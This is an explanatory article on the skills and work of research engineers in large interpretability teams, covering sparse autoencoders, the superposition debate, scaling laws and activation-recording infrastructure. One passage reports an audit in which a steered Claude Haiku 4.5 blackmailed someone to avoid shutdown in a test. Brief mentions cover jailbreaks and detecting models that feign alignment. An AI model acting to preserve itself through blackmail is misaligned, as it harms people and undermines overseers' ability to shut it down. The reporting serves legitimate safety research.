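# Research engineers in large interpretability teams: skills, entry, training and the place of conceptual work

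## Interpretability teams and their two job titles

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image recognisers and most of what people now call AI. A network's makers choose its general structure, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the network's behaviour by hand, its makers can't tell just by looking at those numbers why it gives one answer and not another. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that the largest teams pursue, tries to work out what procedure the numbers carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, for concrete scientific and engineering ends. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)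 is stricter. It holds that an explanation applies only to a particular behaviour on a particular range of inputs, and that researchers have to test it by changing the internal part in question and checking that the output changes as predicted.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs one of the largest interpretability teams and hires for it mainly under two titles, research engineer and research scientist. Both jobs center on the same few technical objects.

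### Activations, features and superposition

A language model contains two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Training sets the parameters, which then stay fixed. The model computes activations as it processes an input. Each layer takes in a list of them, does simple arithmetic and passes on a new list. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in September 2025 on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that researchers can see every one of these numbers but "just don't know what any of it means."

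Researchers first hoped that each neuron, meaning each single position in the list, would stand for one thing, but often it didn't seem to. A famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and most of them moved on from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in activation space that appears to stand for one recognisable concept. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers, and the more of that pattern the list contains, the more strongly the concept is present. A feature can follow a meaning across different words. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, an account of work on Claude, reports that the same features became active whether researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese.

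Since 2022, the leading explanation for why networks spread concepts over many neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic researchers argued for this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks on artificial data whose true features they knew in advance. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), those networks represented more features by using overlapping directions, which caused some interference between the features. This depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible concepts are relevant to any one word, so overlapping directions rarely need to be in use together.

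### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is the problem, the obvious remedy is to recover the separate features from the neurons that mix them. Researchers train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to do this. Its single hidden layer is many times wider than the activation it takes in, and each unit in that layer stands for one candidate feature. The full set of features is called the dictionary, so the method is also known as dictionary learning.

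Take a layer so small that its activation has four numbers, and a dictionary of eight features. The model is processing the word "Seine" in a French text, and the activation is (2, 4, 2, 2). Suppose that feature 2 stands for rivers and feature 5 for French. (All of this is invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| Feature | Direction | Match with (2, 4, 2, 2) | Threshold | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
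| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, rivers | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | **2** |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5, French | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 5 | 1 | **4** |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, multiplies the activation by each direction, number by number, and adds up the products to measure how well the two match. It then subtracts a threshold learned in training and sets any negative result to zero. This leaves two features, which let us read the activation's four numbers as "French, and a river". The second half, the decoder, adds 2 × (0, 1, 0, 0) to 4 × (½, ½, ½, ½) to recover the activation, (2, 4, 2, 2).

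The second neuron has a value of 4, half from the river feature and half from the French feature, so nobody could interpret it by looking at it alone. Some overlap is unavoidable because the dictionary has eight directions and four dimensions have room for only four perpendicular ones. The recovery works because only two features are active. If all eight were active, we would have to infer eight unknown strengths from only four numbers.

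Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features are. Researchers feed it a very large number of activations and adjust its directions and thresholds to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average. In the version that the company's interpretability team set out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the loss for one activation is

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert$$

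where **x** is the original activation, **x̂** the rebuilt one, *f*ᵢ the strength of feature *i* and **d**ᵢ its direction. The first term is the reconstruction error. It grows as the rebuilt numbers drift from the originals, so it pushes the autoencoder to keep the information. The second term is the sparsity penalty, a charge on the total strength of the active features, which pushes it to use few of them. The number λ sets how much sparsity is worth in lost accuracy. The length of the direction appears in the penalty to close a loophole: otherwise training could make every strength tiny and every direction long, and the charge would all but disappear.

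In the toy case, the activation (2, 4, 2, 2) also equals 2 of feature 1, 4 of feature 2, 2 of feature 3 and 2 of feature 4. The reconstruction error is zero for both this account and the French river, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is 10 for this account and 6 for the French river. The penalty also tends to make a trained autoencoder understate how strongly its features are present. In the French river account, reporting both strengths a third of a unit too low adds 1/3 to the error but takes 2/3 off the penalty. Researchers call this tendency shrinkage, and Anthropic listed it among the things still to fix.

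Real dictionaries are much larger. In one set of runs on a one-layer language model, Anthropic used 131,072 features. With λ at 2, about 100 of them were active on a typical input and the normalised reconstruction error was 3%; with λ at 10, about 20 were active and the error was 13%. When the team replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones, the model kept about 98% of its predictive performance in the first case and 91% in the second. The mathematics doesn't determine which setting is better. The team wrote that it had no gold-standard measure of a good dictionary, and it used its judgement to pick the λ that gave the most useful features. By then it was training dictionaries with millions of features. That takes a great deal of computing, which is why some researchers came to see superposition as an engineering problem.

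A dictionary could also be readable to people but irrelevant to the model. In the same set of updates, Jack Lindsey tested for this by setting an active feature's strength to zero or doubling it, then measuring how much worse the model's predictions got. Changing features generally hurt predictions more than other disturbances of similar size did, though he called the results preliminary.

An attribution graph represents the features active on one prompt as points, with arrows for how much each one influenced the others and the output. It shows how the concepts the autoencoder identified led to the answer.

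### The dispute over superposition

All of this assumes that superposition is the reason neurons look muddled, and work published in 2026 challenged that assumption. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as SAE features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) went further in October. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote some of the research that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks that the neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped contour, which cat faces and car fronts share. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Working with modern AI tools, he now estimates that about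 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

Nanda, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. That seems a fair worry, because "pointed things" is a broader meaning than "cats", and almost any neuron can be said to have a single meaning if the label is broad enough. The jump from 1.7% to 70% may come partly from better tools and partly from a looser standard, and Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis.

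In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) approached the question in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. They found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can pass this test and still contribute different things on different occasions. In their example, one neuron adds "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the Gospel writer.

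If neurons turn out to be directly readable, teams will have less need for giant dictionaries and the people who build them, although Cammarata's alternative, running experiments on neurons with large numbers of AI agents, would also take plenty of software. SAEs remain in use for now, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) include a new variant. The hypothesis may have been useful even if it proves wrong. In 2024 Tom Henighan, one of the researchers behind that year's updates, compared it to caloric, the weightless fluid that scientists once thought heat was. Caloric doesn't exist, but Sadi Carnot used the idea to work out the cycle that still underlies the theory of heat engines.

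### How many people do this

Mechanistic interpretability had very few jobs, at least until recently. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in the field worldwide, 17 of them its own. It had hired ten people for this work in 2023.

That figure is out of date. The most recent detailed count is from September 2025. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese listed organisations and guessed the number of staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The ten he labels "Interpretability" add up to 122 full-time equivalents, out of about 600 in technical AI safety. Anthropic has 40 of these, and two young organisations, Goodfire and Transluce, have 29 and 15. Most of the rest are in small companies and university groups.

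These numbers could be off by a lot. McAleese gives every organisation a single label, so Google DeepMind's researchers, including Nanda's team, fall in a miscellaneous category and aren't counted in the 122. Commenters thought his figures for both DeepMind and Anthropic were too low, but some of Anthropic's 40 may do other kinds of safety research. Rob Wiblin, introducing Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast that same month, said "potentially hundreds of people" were involved, which presumably includes students and part-timers. It is reasonable to conclude that the field at least doubled in a year and a half, though the 2024 and 2025 counts don't measure quite the same thing. Anthropic's share is about a third in both, which partly explains why so much of the public evidence about these jobs comes from that company.

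### Titles and tasks

Teams hire research engineers mainly for skill in building software and systems for research, and research scientists mainly for a record of posing and answering research questions. The titles reflect how a person was hired more than what they do day to day. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* posting, as it stood in January 2026, calls for years of software experience but includes running and analysing experiments among the duties, while its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* posting includes the expectation that every member of the team writes code. Anthropic's *Join our team* page lists some openings elsewhere in the company that carry both titles.

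The tasks themselves are easier to tell apart. For example, writing software to shuffle the whole collection of activations before training an autoencoder is engineering. A model produces activations in the order of the text, so neighbouring ones tend to be similar. Without shuffling, the autoencoder would get a long run of activations from text about French rivers and then none for hours. Shuffling takes one line of code for four-number activations, but it is a serious project for the petabytes that Anthropic mentions (one petabyte is a million gigabytes).

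Defining a feature is conceptual work, which means work on what the basic notions mean, what counts as an explanation, and what theory would predict the findings. The definition above, a direction that "appears to stand for one recognisable concept", leaves a lot open, including who judges this. Teams often let software score how interpretable a feature is, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that networks with random parameters do about as well on such scores as trained ones. A definition based on the score would therefore find features in a network that has learned nothing. Human labels can also be unreliable. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes features that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that turned out to be active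 on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection at all.

Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, and three colleagues proposed a different starting point in the 2024 updates. They wrote that a feature is both a representation of the input and an action on the output, and should be sparse in both respects. They added two terms to the autoencoder's loss to capture this idea and tried it on a one-layer model. The resulting features seemed about as good as the ordinary ones, but they didn't consider the result conclusive.

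A question about meaning had become an equation and then a training run, and the same few people worked on it throughout. Two of Olah's three co-authors, Adly Templeton and Trenton Bricken, also co-wrote that month's recipe for training autoencoders. So did Henighan, who wrote the note on caloric and contributed to a study of how to allocate computing power to dictionaries. This overlap is better evidence than any job posting that one person may do both kinds of work, though it comes from a team of 17, and larger teams may divide the labour more sharply. It also makes a team's skill mix, the proportions in which it combines engineering, experimental, theoretical and management skills, hard to judge from outside, because a head count by title would record only one of Henighan's roles.

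## The argument that engineering became the bottleneck

In April 2024 Anthropic was advertising for research engineers because, it said, superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". It called superposition the main blocker to understanding language models. That June its interpretability team wrote in a blog post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), "To continue making this progress, we need more engineers." The team expected this to surprise anyone who knew only its early papers, such as *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had needed little engineering. It then had 18 members and wanted at least five senior engineers and two managers.

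The June post is the more cautious of the two, because it calls engineering only "one of the major bottlenecks". The April wording is closer to the engineering bottleneck claim proper, which is that a shortage of engineering holds interpretability back more than a shortage of ideas does. Anthropic never set the argument out step by step, but to get from superposition to a hiring plan it needs something like these premises:

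1. Dictionary learning works well enough on superposition that nobody has to replace the basic approach.
2. Its results improve with scale, meaning larger dictionaries, more activations and larger models.
3. What limits scale is engineering labour, and not ideas or computing power.

If all of them hold, hiring engineers is the obvious thing to do. But the public evidence was thin when the posting went up. Anthropic based the posting on *Towards Monosemanticity*, its October 2023 paper, which had extracted readable features from a one-layer model. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They wrote that the earlier work had left open whether the method would work on large models at all.

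### What larger dictionaries buy

For Anthropic's April 2024 updates, Jack Lindsey and four colleagues studied how extra compute (the total amount of arithmetic) affects sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the output activations of the third layer of a small four-layer language model, varying the number of features in the dictionary and the number of training steps, each of which used one batch of a few thousand activations. For activations of a fixed length, compute is proportional to features times steps, so doubling both takes four times as much. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues later trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, 256 times the 131,072 in the small runs, so each training step would take 256 times as much compute even on activations of the same length.

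A team with a fixed budget has to decide how to split it, and the study's method was to try many combinations and record the lowest loss that each budget could reach. When Templeton and colleagues did the same on Claude 3 Sonnet, the lowest loss fell approximately as a power law:

$$L \propto C^{-a}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* the compute and *a* a positive constant. Under such a law, every doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. If *a* were 0.1 (an invented value), each doubling would remove about 7% of the loss, and halving the loss would take about a thousand times the compute. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. A team can fit patterns like these on small runs and use them to choose the settings for a large one, which is how Anthropic chose the number of steps for its 34-million-feature run.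 The company left the units off some of its plots and didn't disclose the model's size, so outsiders can't work out how much compute a given improvement took.

The loss fell as the dictionaries grew, but the share of dead features rose. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active on a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

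| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The last step up multiplied the size of the dictionary by eight and the number of live features by a little over four. Some of the dead features may just be very rare, and the team expected better training methods to make others active. The larger dictionaries also had an advantage, because the rarer a concept is in text, the larger the dictionary has to be before the concept gets its own feature. I think this is better support for scaling than the loss curves, since it concerns the features themselves.

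Lindsey and his co-authors warned that the link between a low loss and useful features was imperfect and "may break down at sufficient scale". Templeton and colleagues had seen an example of this when they tried a differently shaped sparsity penalty to reduce shrinkage. It improved the proxy measures but made the features harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

There may also be a limit that no amount of scale removes. Researchers at OpenAI fitted a law of their own to one layer of GPT-4, which Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write as

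$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

where *L* is now the reconstruction error alone, *n* the number of features in the dictionary and *k* the number active at once. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, *B*(*k*), stays where it is however large *n* becomes. If it is small, then bigger dictionaries will eventually do the job, and if it is large they won't.

Zaher and colleagues fitted a simpler form of the law, without the floor, at each of the 68 layers of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, using 844 autoencoders that Google had released. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied by layer, and the shape of the activations helped to predict it. They picture a layer's activations as lying on or near a curved surface in the space of possible activations. A sparse autoencoder builds each activation from a few straight directions, so fitting the surface is a bit like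 covering a ball with flat tiles. Smaller tiles fit better, but it takes many more of them. The team also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces. There, the number of independent directions in which a surface extends determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and the curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary they tried.

The wall in the paper's title is still a hypothesis. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes to compare, which is too few to distinguish a floor in the error from slow improvement, and the team could estimate a floor at only six layers in each model. If the hypothesis is right, reducing some of the remaining error would require research to invent a different kind of dictionary.

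A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four leading kinds of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in its activations, but nobody knows the true features of those activations. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, so the 7–9% doesn't carry over to Claude, but a team still can't tell from the reconstruction figure whether its features are right.

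### The error terms

Anthropic's next large project used features in attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts the output of a block of the model's neurons instead of rebuilding an activation. In the cross-layer version, each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later layers. The researchers could then replace the neurons with these features and study the substitute model. On test prompts that an 18-layer model completed correctly but without high confidence, the largest substitute gave the same next word as the original about half the time.

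To make a graph match the original model exactly on one prompt, the researchers add the missing part back in as "error nodes". These influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what causes them, and nobody can say what they represent. Ameisen and colleagues call what these nodes hide "dark matter", and it can include the whole explanation. In one example, a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling and mixed capitals, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

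The team attributed this partly to scale, because its dictionaries were too small to hold every concept the model might represent. It also measured how much of a graph's influence ran through features instead of errors, using two scores. On the stricter score, which counts only paths that lead all the way back to the words of the prompt, ordinary transcoders with ten million features got 0.37 and a cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features got 0.61. On the more lenient score, they got 0.78 and 0.80. The team wrote that this change of design was the biggest methodological improvement and that adding features brought "large but diminishing returns". This is about as close as the published record comes to a direct comparison between a better idea and a bigger dictionary. The better idea helped more, but using it required building software for a transcoder that was much harder to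 train.

Larger dictionaries also had drawbacks. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. Such features tended to be narrower in larger dictionaries. They also altered features and compared the effects in the substitute model with those in the original. The sizes of the effects diverged over successive layers, and the divergence was worse for larger dictionaries.

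The graphs take as given the output of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words each word draws on. This gap is unrelated to the size of the dictionary. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because B was marked as the correct option. It did not show how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, because that happened in the attention step. The team said its graphs were "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind, and called a better treatment of attention one of the most important directions for future work.

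### Google DeepMind's decision

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, but in 2025 it decided to lower their priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in a post. They argued that if the method was ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, it should already do something useful today. So they compared sparse autoencoders with the best simple alternative on a practical task.

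The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The simple alternative to using the autoencoder's features was a linear probe, which is close to a single row of the autoencoder's encoder. Researchers fit one direction that separates labelled harmful examples from harmless ones, then measure how well each new activation matches it. The team expected features to do better on unfamiliar material, because an ordinary probe can use every number in the activation and may rely on accidental patterns in the training data, whereas a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should pick up what matters. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and were disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to do what it should refuse) that the training examples didn't include.

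The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, and it also handled new examples of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team then trained autoencoders on chat data, in case the original training data had included too little of it, but this closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations were also clearly worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discards information the task needs.

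Features helped the team in one way, by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts ending in brackets. The researchers removed these differences and noted that doing so slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect the brackets.

Smith and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't have changed course over this result alone, and cited other negative findings on classifying text, making models forget things and steering their behaviour. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had found that simple baselines could match the method even on tasks where it first looked promising, including identifying poor datasets. This support isn't wholly independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan are authors of both pieces of work. In an accompanying post, *takeaways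 from our recent work on sae probing*, the lead authors added that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

The DeepMind team didn't call the method useless, and said it is extremely hard to tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one. But its advice to those who kept working on the method bears directly on the engineering claim. It recommended that they spend much less effort on reducing reconstruction error at a given sparsity, the kind of improvement a scaling law is meant to deliver, and more on finding out why features fail.

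### The replies

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, gave the best answer, arguing that the experiment didn't test what it was meant to test. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into human concepts with nothing missing, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might do no better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because a simple combination of human concepts isn't guaranteed to be the best rule for the task. In his view, when a simple method beats features, we should usually lower our estimate of how much the task needs interpretability, but not necessarily our opinion of autoencoders in particular.

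Another commenter noted that the test started with a human concept and looked for it in the model. If the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the benchmark's, the autoencoder could have found the model's version correctly and still done worse than the probes. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against the method if probes work there and features don't. He added that he would have been happy if features had come close, but that a large gap meant they had missed the right concepts, whatever the reason.

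I find Marks persuasive on what the experiment shows about features, and the DeepMind team persuasive on what to do next. A tool that is hard to build needs another use if a simple one does the job better. Peng, Movva and colleagues propose one in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that autoencoders may be weaker for acting on concepts we already know, but argue that they are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. A linear probe can't do that, because someone has to label the examples first. This fits the DeepMind result, because the brackets were such a discovery.

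Marks also conceded that the many people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features, which they could use to check that nothing dangerous had been overlooked, probably needed to change their views a lot. He had never shared that hope, and believed that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should already be useful. A complete list is the goal that requires the most features, storage and engineers, while someone who wants good leads for an investigation can stop scaling much earlier.

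### Where the method stood in 2026

Anthropic kept using features, though it described them more modestly. Its June 2026 updates called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. Typically its researchers find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, see which features were active, and then monitor those features elsewhere or build an attribution graph from them. But even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or word choice. Researchers in the company's fellows programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training. An AI judge preferred the resulting features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn, but they were worse than ordinary features at picking out one turn from ten (74% against 95%).

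Researchers usually work out what a feature means from the text that activates it most and the words it makes more likely. In the May updates, Anthropic researchers tested these descriptions on ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a certain prompt when they altered its strength. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions, barely better than chance, and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each candidate connects to. Ten groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that many labels describe when a feature is active, not what it does.

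The same method did help in an audit. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one was connected to features for acting on it. The researchers strengthened that feature in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses, but this time it carried out the blackmail. Strengthening the other candidates had no such effect.

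The premise that dictionary learning works well enough is fairly sound if the features are used to find leads that researchers then test by experiment. It doesn't hold if dictionary learning is supposed to solve superposition, as the April 2024 posting implied, and doubts about whether superposition is the right diagnosis weaken it further.

### Engineers, compute or ideas

Even if bigger dictionaries were always better, a team would still have to show that it lacked engineers rather than compute or ideas. Each shortage should look different from inside the team. A team short of engineers has idle processors or slow software, and researchers who can't run experiments because nobody has built the tools. A team short of compute has working software and jobs waiting in a queue. A team short of ideas can run whatever it likes, but finds that larger runs lower the loss without improving anything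 it cares about. Records of processor use, queue times and how staff spend their days would do much to show which shortage a team has.

No interpretability team seems to have published such records. The closest is an anecdote in Anthropic's June 2024 post. The team had shuffled its activations with a quick method that made every job read all of the data, and as the data grew to 100 terabytes, shuffling went from taking hours to taking days. The team then adapted a better method from a blog post and said it no longer had to think about shuffling. This is good evidence that a shortage of labour slowed the research for a while. But the team said the problem was neither novel nor cutting-edge, and one piece of work solved it. The team also wrote the post to recruit engineers and picked its examples with that in mind.

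The scaling law shows that results improve with compute, but not whether engineering or hardware was scarce. Usable compute is roughly the number of processors multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them, so an engineer who doubles the efficiency gives the team the same gain as a manager who doubles the number of processors. This is a reason to hire engineers, who may well be cheaper than processors.

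Three weeks before Anthropic's blog post called for more engineers, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model had taken. They called this untenable and said that the field had to find "significantly more efficient algorithms". They also distinguished superficial limitations from deeply fundamental ones that "require novel research". The paper and the blog post can be consistent, since a team may need engineers this year and new ideas in later years, but the phrase "primarily an engineering challenge" is hard to reconcile with the paper.

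Research can also remove engineering work. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder on each activation only once, so longer training meant generating, storing and shuffling more activations. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) distinguishes the number of distinct activations from the total number of training presentations. For each dictionary size, it estimates the point at which fresh activations stop adding much and how much storage a team could save. If the estimates hold up on large models, teams can reduce some of the storage problem without writing a faster shuffle.

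Anthropic would object to separating people from ideas, since its post calls research and engineering inseparable. That is probably true of the team, but it weakens the bottleneck claim as an explanation, because a shortage of people who can do both is a shortage of researchers as much as of engineers. Head counts don't help much either, because although the team may have doubled after 2024, by McAleese's estimate, its compute, its methods and the models it studied were also changing.

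The post also says that the team doesn't invest heavily in infrastructure for a research idea until it has seen some success, since many ideas don't work out. This explains the bottleneck better than the slogan does. Under that policy, a shortage of engineering will always follow a good result, because work builds up on the idea that has just succeeded. Dictionary learning was in that position in the spring of 2024. Attention, which the 2025 graphs couldn't explain, still had no method worth scaling.

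## Storing activations and training on many GPUs

To train a sparse autoencoder, a team runs the language model on a large body of text, records the activations at one or more layers, stores and shuffles them, trains the autoencoder on them and evaluates the result. This would take a moment on a laptop with four-number activations and eight features, but with a commercial model each step is too large for a single machine. Recording is hard because the model is so large, shuffling is hard because there is so much data, and training is hard because the autoencoder can have more parameters than fit on a GPU (the kind of processor that runs most neural networks).

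### Recording activations from a trillion-parameter model

On a small model, recording activations takes a few lines of code. A researcher attaches a function to the chosen layer that copies its activations each time the model computes them. Goodfire's February 2026 post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains why this wasn't enough for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters.

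Goodfire wanted one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. It estimates that tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful autoencoder on a small model, but that a model of this size needs billions because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions. Collecting activations for 3 billion tokens would take 347 days at 100 tokens a second, the company's example of a naive speed.

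The team started from an inference server, software that companies use to answer many users' requests at once. It chose the open-source SGLang over its main rival, vLLM, because it expected to need a smaller change to the code. Inference servers are fast because they rearrange the work, and each rearrangement makes recording activations harder.

The server combines tokens from waiting requests into one long list and cuts long texts into chunks, so one document's activations arrive in pieces, mixed with pieces of other documents. An autoencoder could still train on them, but nobody could look up which text had made a feature active. The team had to write code that splits each batch back into its documents and labels every activation with its document and position. This code was easy to get wrong because some of SGLang's internal records mean different things depending on whether the model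 is processing a prompt or generating text.

The model was also split across eight GPUs, each computing part of every layer. A function that copies the activations at the wrong moment gets eight fragments or eight identical copies. Goodfire copies them right after the GPUs combine their partial results within the layer, so it doesn't have to assemble fragments.

Servers often record a sequence of GPU operations in advance and replay it, which makes it hard to include a step that saves activations only some of the time. Replay helps mainly when a model is generating text, which is much slower than reading existing text because the model produces one token at a time instead of processing many at once. To produce training data, Goodfire only needed the model to read, so it prepared the texts beforehand and did not use replay.

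The last problem was moving the activations off the GPU without making the GPU wait. Goodfire did this in three stages:

1. The GPU copies the activation into a reserved area of its own memory, which is quick because the data never leaves the chip. It also puts a short note in a queue, giving the location of the copy and the text it belongs to.
2. A separate thread on the ordinary processor reads the queue, waits until the copy is complete, and moves it to main memory.
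3. Another thread sorts the activations by document, compresses them and writes them to disk at whatever speed the disk allows.

An eight-GPU machine recorded 14,000 tokens a second this way. Ten machines finished in about six hours, where a more naive approach would have taken them closer to a week. The result took up about 33 terabytes (33,000 gigabytes) after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. At that size each machine was writing only about 150 megabytes a second, so the difficulty was mostly in the waiting and not in the volume. The whole job used about 480 GPU-hours, against more than 13,000 for a week on the same machines. (The per-token, per-second and GPU-hour figures are calculated from Goodfire's.)

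Goodfire then trained an autoencoder and used its features to steer the model partway through its reasoning. The post shows examples of this but doesn't report how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. It also ends with a hiring notice, and nobody outside the company has checked the speeds. The post is still convincing about the skills involved, because almost none of it concerns features or superposition. The work requires knowing how inference servers schedule work and how data moves between a GPU and the rest of the machine. Engineers also build less of this from scratch now. For its earlier autoencoders on R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, Goodfire used its own inference engine, according to the company's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*.

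### Storing activations or computing them again

A team can avoid storing activations by training the autoencoder while the language model runs and discarding each batch after use. Most large projects store them instead. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) give the best public explanation in *Gemma Scope*, the paper on the large set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its open Gemma 2 models. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again.

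If that is right, storing activations is cheaper than recomputing them from the second autoencoder on. If running the model over the text costs 1 unit and storing the results costs 0.1, training *n* autoencoders one after another costs *n* units with recomputation and 1.1 with storage, excluding the training itself and reading from disk. Google trained more than 2,000 autoencoders in about 400 groups, each covering one location in one model at one dictionary size, so it reused each set of activations many times.

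Recomputing activations makes more sense if the team knows every setting it wants in advance, because it can then train all the autoencoders side by side on a single run of the model. Lieberum and colleagues accept this, but they wanted to be able to change the sparsity setting or retrain at any time. They add that a hard limit on disk space or disks that are too slow would also favour recomputation.

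Storing activations on disk also makes it easier to recover from failures. When an autoencoder trains on activations from a running language model, a crash in either one stops both. If the activations are stored, the training job can restart and read them again without the language model.

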